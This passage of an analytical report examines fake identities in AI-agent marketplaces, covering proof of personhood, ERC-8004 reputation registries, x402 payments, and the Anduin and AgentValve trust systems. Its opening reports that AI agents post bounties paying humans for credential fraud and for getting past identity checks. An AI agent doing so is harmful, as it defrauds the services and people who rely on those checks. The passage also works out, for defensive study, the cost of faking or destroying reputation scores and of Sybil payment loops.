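Renting spreads the payment over time. Bounties that AI agents post for human workers on one marketplace give a rough guide to the price. Some of the tasks involve credential fraud or getting past identity checks, and a study that Porcelli cites puts the median bounty for these at \$25. If \$25 buys a single sign-up, it is a set-up cost, *c*, and the attacker earns it back from the invented identity in 63 days. If the attacker has to pay it every month, it adds 83 cents a day to the running cost, *k*, and the attacker loses 43 cents a day on the identity, however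 slowly the site removes fakes.

Repeated checks can turn the first situation into the second. *BioBind* (2026) reports that World has a face check that runs on the user's phone. World also has a draft design in which a closed program in a secure part of a cloud computer processes the raw images and signs the result. A face check should stop a buyer who has only the phone, but not one who can pay the original holder for another scan. With monthly checks, the invented identity loses money if each scan costs more than \$12. If one scan serves accounts on ten sites, that threshold rises to \$120.

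Cryptographers have also proposed credentials that are risky for their owners to share. One design reveals the owner's identity after too many uses in the same place. In another, a renter can steal the owner's secret, so the owner risks losing more than the access they meant to rent out. Neither design is yet part of the standard that Porcelli's tokens use.

### One person with a thousand agents

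*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that proof of personhood does not transfer to AI agents, because they have no body to examine and copying them costs almost nothing. A site can use proof of personhood to limit the number of principals (the people agents act for), but even a principal who holds a credential honestly can run any number of agents.

World's answer is AgentKit, a set of tools that lets a website count an agent's actions against the person behind it. According to Browserbase, a company that rents out web browsers for agents, the operator verifies with an Orb and then registers the agent's cryptocurrency wallet in a public record called AgentBook. A website can check that record when the agent makes a request.

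The search company Exa gives each verified person 100 free requests a month, shared across all their agents, according to its *What is AgentKit?* After that, the agents have to pay. Someone with 1,000 agents therefore gets 100 free requests a month, whereas an allowance of 100 per agent would give them 100,000.

In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, an engineer argues that payment alone can't ration scarce goods fairly, because agents that can pay can buy up all the tickets to a concert. But a limit per person deters people from renting others' credentials only if one person's allowance is worth less than the rent. If each person may buy four tickets and each ticket resells at a profit of \$50, a scalper can rent a credential for \$25 and keep \$175. A monthly allowance of a hundred free searches at a cent each is worth only \$1, so nobody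 would pay \$25 to rent a credential for it.

Okta, which sells login systems, is also building a similar control. Its product, Human Principal, would let a service verify the person behind an agent's action and apply rules to that person, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?*

To apply a shared limit, a service has to know whether two agents belong to the same person, but it doesn't need to know who that person is. If all services saw the same identifier for the owner, they could combine their records and follow that person's agents across the web. Using one wallet everywhere creates the same problem, because the wallet's address is an identifier.

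A credential can also specify what an agent may do for its owner. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose identifying an agent by its model, its behavior over time, its cryptographic keys and a signed delegation from a human. The delegation sets permissions and an expiry time. If Ana authorizes an agent to spend \$100 by Friday, a shop can reject a \$200 order, or any order on Saturday. The shop can also hold Ana responsible for what the agent did within those limits.

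A model's fingerprint can't be used to count independent parties, because every copy of the model has the same one. A human's delegation to an agent is more useful for counting, but only if the human's identity is hard to duplicate. Otherwise an operator can invent a new owner for each agent.

Knowing who owns an agent also doesn't show whether what the agent or its owner offers is any good. The people who sold five-star reviews on Facebook were real, and so were many of the people who sent curl reports of invented vulnerabilities. Porcelli likewise accepts that a machine may have written a page that a person vouches for. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) aims to show that someone is "real, unique, and reputable", and it uses a second type of credential alongside personhood credentials.

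### Exclusion, surveillance and control

Any site that requires a proof of personhood excludes people who can't get one. Orbs are available only in some places, and eye disorders may make iris recognition less accurate, according to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*. Government identity covers many more people, but about 635 million live in countries whose identity systems can't verify them digitally, according to the World Bank's *Global Dataset*. The European wallet would also exclude residents of other countries and anyone without a suitable device. World offers its phone check to people who haven't visited an Orb, but the check confirms only that somebody is present, so it can't stop one person from opening ten accounts.

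The main privacy objection is that people can't replace their irises. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman Wants Your Eyeball* (2025) argues that thieves could steal iris codes even if World deletes the photographs, and that victims might struggle to recover their accounts when everyone trusts the biometric proof. World replies that the Orb deletes its data after sending it to the user's phone, and that none of the organizations comparing the codes can read them. The replaceable keys introduced in version 4.0 may limit the damage from a stolen phone, but they can't make a leaked iris code secret again.

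Proponents can point out that ordinary identity checks are often worse. *Identity Verification Is Broken* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a criminal service was offering more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driver's licenses, apparently stolen from an identity verification company. A website that receives only a zero-knowledge proof holds no license scans that could be stolen. But whoever enrolls people still handles sensitive data, and a government that runs a token issuer could learn who has obtained tokens, though not which sites they visit.

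The issuer of a credential can also refuse to grant it. If most websites required World ID, anyone World wrongly rejected would lose access to all of them. A government could also cut someone off by revoking an identity document. In Porcelli's design, tokens already issued would keep working until the end of the period, which gives the person only a short time to appeal.

Accepting several issuers would reduce this power but weaken the limit on accounts. If each issuer gives each person one credential and the issuers don't compare records, a person could open as many as five accounts on a site that accepts five issuers. An attacker could buy all five credentials from the same seller.

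## Reputation and payment among AI agents on ERC-8004 and x402

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, let one person run any number of agents. It went viral in late January 2026 and advertised 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone on the internet and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that it listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. A short script could register millions more agents, and the site could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI model or a person with a script. There may have been fewer than 17,000 people behind the agents, since one person could open several owner accounts.

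Agents on the site earned a score called karma. One agent had 502,223 karma and 18 followers. Outsiders could also edit posts until the site fixed the flaw on February 1, so Wiz questioned whether any of the votes and karma were reliable. Wiz attributed the missing checks to how new such sites are.

A false reputation score does more damage when AI agents use it to decide whom to pay. Two public standards, ERC-8004 and x402, are designed to let agents assess and pay strangers without a company running the market.

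### How the two standards work

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries in which agents could look each other up. The registries are on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can write to for a small fee. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. A reputation registry stores ratings, each a number with optional labels such as "uptime". A third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running on the main networks in May 2026. ERC-8004 launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base.

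x402 takes its name from 402 "Payment Required", a long-dormant response code in the protocol that browsers and websites use. A purchase has four steps:

1. An agent requests something that costs money, such as a data file.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The agent signs a payment authorization, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, and repeats the request.
4. A service called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the fee.

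x402 doesn't require payers to open an account or enter a card number, so it suits very small payments. The median payment is one cent, according to *Anduin*.

### Payments that go in circles

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth \$44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. The study grouped wallets that had the same source of funds or suspiciously similar addresses, then checked whether each payment went to a wallet outside the sender's group.

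| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. A service called lnpay received 31.6 million payments from 337 wallets that a single account had funded, and 98% of the money went back to that account.

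Facilitators paid about \$356,000 in fees for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each. The running cost *k* in the break-even condition is therefore close to zero for an operator moving money in a circle. Ling and colleagues describe the payment count as subsidized and linked to rewards, so a high count may show only that making payments was worthwhile in itself.

Payments within a group may be genuine, because a company that manages wallets for real customers may fund them all from one account. Regular timing and identical amounts are also weak evidence of fakery, since genuine agents make automatic payments at fixed prices. The researchers could trace only \$187,861 paid to services in Coinbase's public catalog of x402 sellers by buyers with no known link to those services. They put independent demand between that figure and \$20.3 million, a range too wide to establish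 how small the market is.

### Registered agents with no service

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registrations.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
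| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost to fabricate or destroy a reputation | \$0.055 | \$0.0042 | \$0.0027 |

By these percentages, roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had a valid file and advertised a service. In a separate count of about 34,000 agents, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that 95% had no clients.

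People may have innocent reasons for registering an agent that does nothing yet. Someone may reserve an identity before building the agent, and some platforms register identities in bulk for their users. Nookplot, one such platform, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to different addresses. But on Ethereum and BSC, more than 90% of the agents that added a file after registering did so within a day, so most of the older empty registrations will probably stay empty.

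### Moving a score with one rating

The reputation registry can calculate the mean of an agent's ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one more rating, *v*, changes the mean to (*nm* + *v*)/(*n* + 1). An attacker who wants the mean to be *t* therefore submits

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

If an agent has ten ratings averaging 90, a rival can reduce the average to 20 by submitting one rating of −680 (11 × 20 − 10 × 90). The registry accepts this because it allows any rating between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

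The designers made the range this wide so that developers could record response times, revenue and other measurements as well as opinions. A plain average of all the values is therefore meaningless even when nobody cheats. Some reviewers use the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100, so an agent rated 5 out of 5 and 95 out of 100 averages 50.

Capping ratings at 100 would rule out the −680 but not the attack. To raise the mean to *t*, the attacker would need

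*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

ratings of 100, rounded up. Ten ratings averaging 80 take ten more to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale. On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one extra rating to reach 90, so the median attack cost in the table is the fee for posting one rating.

Having many ratings protects an agent only slightly more than having few. On a scale of 0 to 100, pushing the score of the agent with the most ratings below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero, which would cost 46 cents at Base's median fee.

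Attackers have had little to gain so far. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in x402 payments, though that is 259 times the cost of changing its score. The researchers did not establish that manipulated scores had cost anyone money. The danger would grow with the sums involved, because AI models already favor highly rated products when they shop.

### How certain the Sybil flags are

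A new wallet usually can't post a rating until somebody sends it money for the fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the first account that funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source, including trails on different blockchains. They did not count smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders.

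A shared funder is a reason for suspicion, and the researchers call the groups "candidate" campaigns. As in the study of x402 payments, unrelated customers would look like a single party if a company funded their wallets from one account. The method can also miss attackers who fund each wallet from a different source. The true share of Sybils could therefore be higher or lower than the table shows.

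The evidence is stronger for the largest groups, whose members moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or completed task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that x402 uses for USDC, although some may have paid from another wallet.

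Even if one party controls a group, it may not be trying to deceive anyone. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BSC. Sellers buying praise would not lower their own scores. Some groups could be attacking rivals, and others could be automated testing services that use many wallets. Either would mislead a buyer who counts each wallet as an independent opinion.

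### What the protocol warns about and how to repair it

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents and that summaries of ratings are open to spam unless readers choose whose ratings to count. It leaves that choice to reputation systems for reviewers, which its designers expected others to build. It also warns that the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are safe. The attack on the plain average shows what happens to a buyer who ignores these warnings. Following them requires a list of reliable reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such reviewer-reputation system existed yet.

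That version of the specification also required an agent to authorize each reviewer in advance. The registry in the study lets anyone except the agent's owner or operator post a rating. Prior authorization would have stopped the rival from posting the −680 rating, but a dishonest agent could have authorized only its friends.

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations:

- Define a standard test of whether an agent is active, and hide agents that fail it from search.
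- Give each label a fixed unit and range, and define one standard overall rating.
- Replace the mean with a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence.
- Require each rating to refer to a payment or a completed task.
- Make influence cost more as the sums at stake grow, for instance through a deposit that reviewers lose if a dispute goes against them.
- Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and limit the influence of each group.

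The first two would make the registry easier to use but wouldn't make false ratings expensive. A median would help only slightly. An attacker would need 1,553 false ratings to outnumber 1,552 honest ones and control the median, and those would cost \$4.19 in total at Base's fee.

Requiring a payment before each rating would protect agents from false criticism better than from false praise. A rival would have to buy something from an agent before leaving it a bad rating, although the typical purchase costs only a cent. A dishonest agent could send money to its own Sybils and have them pay it back, as the wallets around lnpay did. Each Sybil could then show a genuine payment, while the agent kept its money.

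The last two recommendations deal more directly with cost. Grouping wallets by funder works until attackers fund them separately. Grouping them by verified identity, for example through World's agent credentials, would be harder to evade, but honest reviewers would need credentials too.

### Reputation from payments

*Anduin*, published in November 2026, describes a system that replaces ratings with records of who paid whom. It was written by employees of Circle, a payments company that issues USDC and would benefit if agents used it for more payments. The paper justifies ignoring ratings partly by citing Xiong and colleagues for a total of fewer than 4,000 ratings, but their study counted 155,300. The lower figure may be a count of reviewers, who total 3,767 across the three blockchains. *Anduin*'s objection that reviewers can fake ratings doesn't depend on the number.

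The system uses a graph with buyers on one side and providers on the other. Each link records how much a buyer has paid a provider, usually over the past 90 days. To recommend a new provider to Ana's agent, the system looks for other buyers who have paid a provider her agent already uses, and checks which other providers they have paid.

Simpler rankings from the same data are easy to manipulate. If a marketplace ranks providers by number of payments or users, an attacker can create wallets and have them pay the attacker's own service. The marketplace could count only users who share a provider with Ana's agent. This is a form of collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought" lists. The attacker can then have each fake wallet first make a tiny payment to a provider that Ana's agent uses. If the marketplace instead adds up what such users spend at each provider,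 the attacker needs only one wallet. It can pay a cent to the shared provider and a million dollars to the attacker's own service, so the attacker keeps the million.

Anduin uses maximum flow, as SumUp does for votes, and sets the capacity of each link from past payments. Trust flows from Ana's agent to a provider it has paid, then to another of that provider's customers, and finally to the candidate service. An attacker can create the last link for free by paying itself, but the link before it requires a payment to an honest provider, which the attacker can't recover. If an attacker spends \$1 at providers Ana's agent already uses, its service can't score more than \$1 with her agent, even with a thousand wallets.

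The paper compares three versions with an example like this. Ana's agent has paid a translation service \$4. Ben has paid \$8 to that service and \$8 to a candidate, and Carla has paid \$1 to each.

- Plain flow gives the candidate a score of \$4, because that is all the trust Ana's agent has to pass on.
- Summed flow treats Ben and Carla separately, so \$4 through Ben and \$1 through Carla make \$5.
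- Amplified flow multiplies the original \$4 by the number of other buyers and lets them share the result. The limit becomes \$8, and Ben's payments can use all of it.

Plain flow gives many candidates the same score, so it ranks them poorly. The other two versions give more credit when several buyers agree, which distinguishes candidates better.

### Anduin's results

The researchers collected 66.1 million x402 payments, worth \$6.1 million, between March and August 2026. To test the rankings, they used data up to June 21 to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to rank first for every buyer in the test.

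| Ranking method | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of attack | Cost as share of buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.7% | \$217,539 | 526% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | \$358 | 0.9% |
| Spending by shared users | 12.1% | \$0.02 | Almost 0% |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | \$4,673 | 11.3% |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | \$4,330 | 10.5% |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | \$8,259 | 20.0% |

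Amplified flow is therefore about as accurate as collaborative filtering and 23 times as expensive to attack. The paper's headline accuracy of 23.6%, compared with 3.7% for usage, comes from a variant that gives less weight to large payments, while the 20% attack cost is for the version in the table. The variant's lead over collaborative filtering, which scores 23.2%, amounts to about three buyers.

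Ranking by usage looks safe only because an attacker would have to exceed one provider's very large number of payments to rank first. Reaching the top ten costs \$848. These figures assume that the attacker pays a fee of 1.7 cents per payment, but facilitators often cover it, so an attack could cost less.

Free transactions could weaken Anduin too. The version in the table counts each payment as its price plus the 1.7-cent fee. If a provider charges a tenth of a cent and a facilitator covers the fees, an attacker can make 1,000 purchases for \$1 and get credit for \$18. Counting only the price avoids this, and in the researchers' tests it lowered accuracy only slightly, to 22.5%.

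The 20% is a share of all the test buyers' combined spending, so it is a poor guide to the cost of attacking one buyer. The largest buyer had spent \$12,612, and ranking first for that buyer alone cost \$291, or 2.3% of that spending. An attacker would recover the \$291 with one \$300 sale. The \$291 also buys real services that the attacker might use or resell.

The test of Anduin covered only 813 of 136,646 buyers. Most of the others bought nothing in the following 30 days, and the test included only those who tried an established provider for the first time. The provider they chose was among Anduin's candidates 91% of the time. Anduin may be less useful to other buyers, because it can connect providers only through shared buyers, and Ling and colleagues found that the 40 busiest recipients on Base had hardly any buyers in common.

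Coordinated wallets might also have made the predictions look more accurate. If an operator uses 50 wallets to pay one of its services and then another, the rest of the payments can be predicted from the first few. The researchers removed payments from a wallet to itself, but not those between different wallets with the same owner.

### When a known provider is corrupt

Anduin's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers a buyer already uses. This may be hard to ensure when buyers can try a new service for a cent. In the data, 51% of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. An attacker could offer a cheap service that works, wait for customers, and then use it to promote a fraudulent one.

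All the money that the attacker's fake buyers pay to the corrupt provider and the fraudulent service would now return to the attacker. Suppose Ana's agent has paid the corrupt provider one cent. Under plain flow, that provider can pass on at most one cent of trust, regardless of the number of fake buyers. Under summed or amplified flow, each fake buyer can add another cent, so 1,000 of them can raise the fraudulent service's score to \$10. Summed and amplified flow, the two versions that predict buyers' choices well, therefore lose their protection against Sybils when a known provider is corrupt.

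A marketplace could reduce the risk by ignoring providers that a buyer has paid only once or only recently, and by limiting how much trust passes through any one provider. But stricter limits leave less information for recommending honest providers, and a patient attacker can wait until the corrupt service has regular customers.

### Limiting payments with AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) blocks payments that exceed a limit, whereas Anduin recommends providers but lets a buyer pay anyone. Each link in AgentValve's trust network records how much money one agent trusts another with, and a payment needs enough unused trust along a path from buyer to seller.

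Suppose Ana's agent trusts Ben's for \$5, and Ben's trusts Carla's for \$5. Ana's agent can then pay Carla's \$5 for a report. Carla's agent gets the money at once, and the system reserves \$5 of trust on both links. What happens next depends on Ana's agent:

- If it reports good service, the reserved trust becomes available again, and Ana's agent gains a direct \$5 link to Carla's.
- If it gives a neutral report or doesn't respond in time, the trust becomes available again but no new link appears.
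- If it reports bad service, the reserved \$5 disappears from both links for good.

Ana doesn't get her money back after a bad report. The system only stops Carla's agent from using the same trust to cheat someone else.

If honest agents trust dishonest ones for a total of \$20, at most \$20 of their payments can be at risk at any moment. This limit stayed the same in simulations with up to 10,000 Sybils, whereas under policies based on the number or value of good reviews, losses grew in proportion to the number of Sybils.

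Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not limit losses over time. If a cheated buyer doesn't report the fraud in time, the seller can use the same trust again. If only half of cheated buyers report, each dollar of trust can be stolen twice on average. An agent that delivers a plausible but false report may get away with it for longer, because the buyer has to notice the problem first.

Malicious buyers can also damage the network by paying honest sellers and then falsely reporting bad service, which destroys trust along the whole path. With paths of up to ten links, \$1 of payments can remove at most \$9 of trust between honest agents. Buyers can also tie up trust by repeatedly leaving payments unresolved until the deadline.

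Processing a common payment on Ethereum costs \$0.04 to \$0.21, and the later report adds to that. The processing cost is reasonable for a \$50 purchase but is 4 to 21 times a typical one-cent x402 payment. Anduin adds no charge to a payment because it only reads existing records.

Honest buyers may also be unable to pay the seller they want. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of up to about \$12. At most half went through. For 44 of the 100, the network didn't contain enough trust by any route. Smaller payments would probably succeed more often, and nearly all payments succeeded in simulated networks with more links. Zhang and colleagues expect the market to grow denser. They cite more than 160 million x402 payments and 550,000 registered agents as evidence of adoption, but the earlier measurements of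 empty registrations and circular payments suggest that this evidence is weak.

### What a new provider has to pay

An honest new provider has no payment history and no links, so neither system can distinguish it from a newly created Sybil. Anduin can't recommend it to anyone until it receives a payment from a buyer who has paid the same provider as some other buyer. The accuracy test excluded such newcomers because it ranked only providers that at least two buyers had paid.

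The newcomer could find its first customers through advertising, a free trial or a curated list. Like an attacker, it could also create its own buyers and have them spend money at popular providers. Reaching the top 25 for all 813 test buyers would cost \$554 under amplified flow. Few newcomers could afford that, since Ling and colleagues found a median lifetime revenue of \$3.96 among the 624 recipients in Coinbase's catalog that had ever received a payment on Base.

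AgentValve lets new providers buy trust. A provider pays a nonrefundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust from a TrustRoot, an agent that the system assumes to be honest. A \$5 fee lets it accept up to \$5 in payments at a time. If its customers are satisfied, it can reuse that trust and gain more. A fraudster who pays \$5 can steal \$5 before a bad report removes the trust, so if every victim reports, the fraudster only breaks even.

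The fee therefore costs an honest provider less per sale the longer it stays in business. If the provider keeps half of each sale as profit, it earns back a \$5 fee after \$10 of sales. But the median seller in the catalog never reached \$4 of sales, so most of them could not have recovered even this fee. A provider could afford a smaller fee, but would then have to start with very small orders. Each TrustRoot also has a limited budget for newcomers, and once that runs out, a new provider has to wait even if it can pay.

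New buyers can start more easily in AgentValve than in Anduin. AgentValve lets them make a first payment through a TrustRoot without any trust of their own. Anduin gives a new buyer no recommendations until it has paid somebody, and suggests starting from a curated list of providers. Someone therefore has to choose the TrustRoots in AgentValve and the listed providers in Anduin. Whoever chooses them can favor established companies or charge newcomers for a place, as the operator of an ordinary marketplace can.
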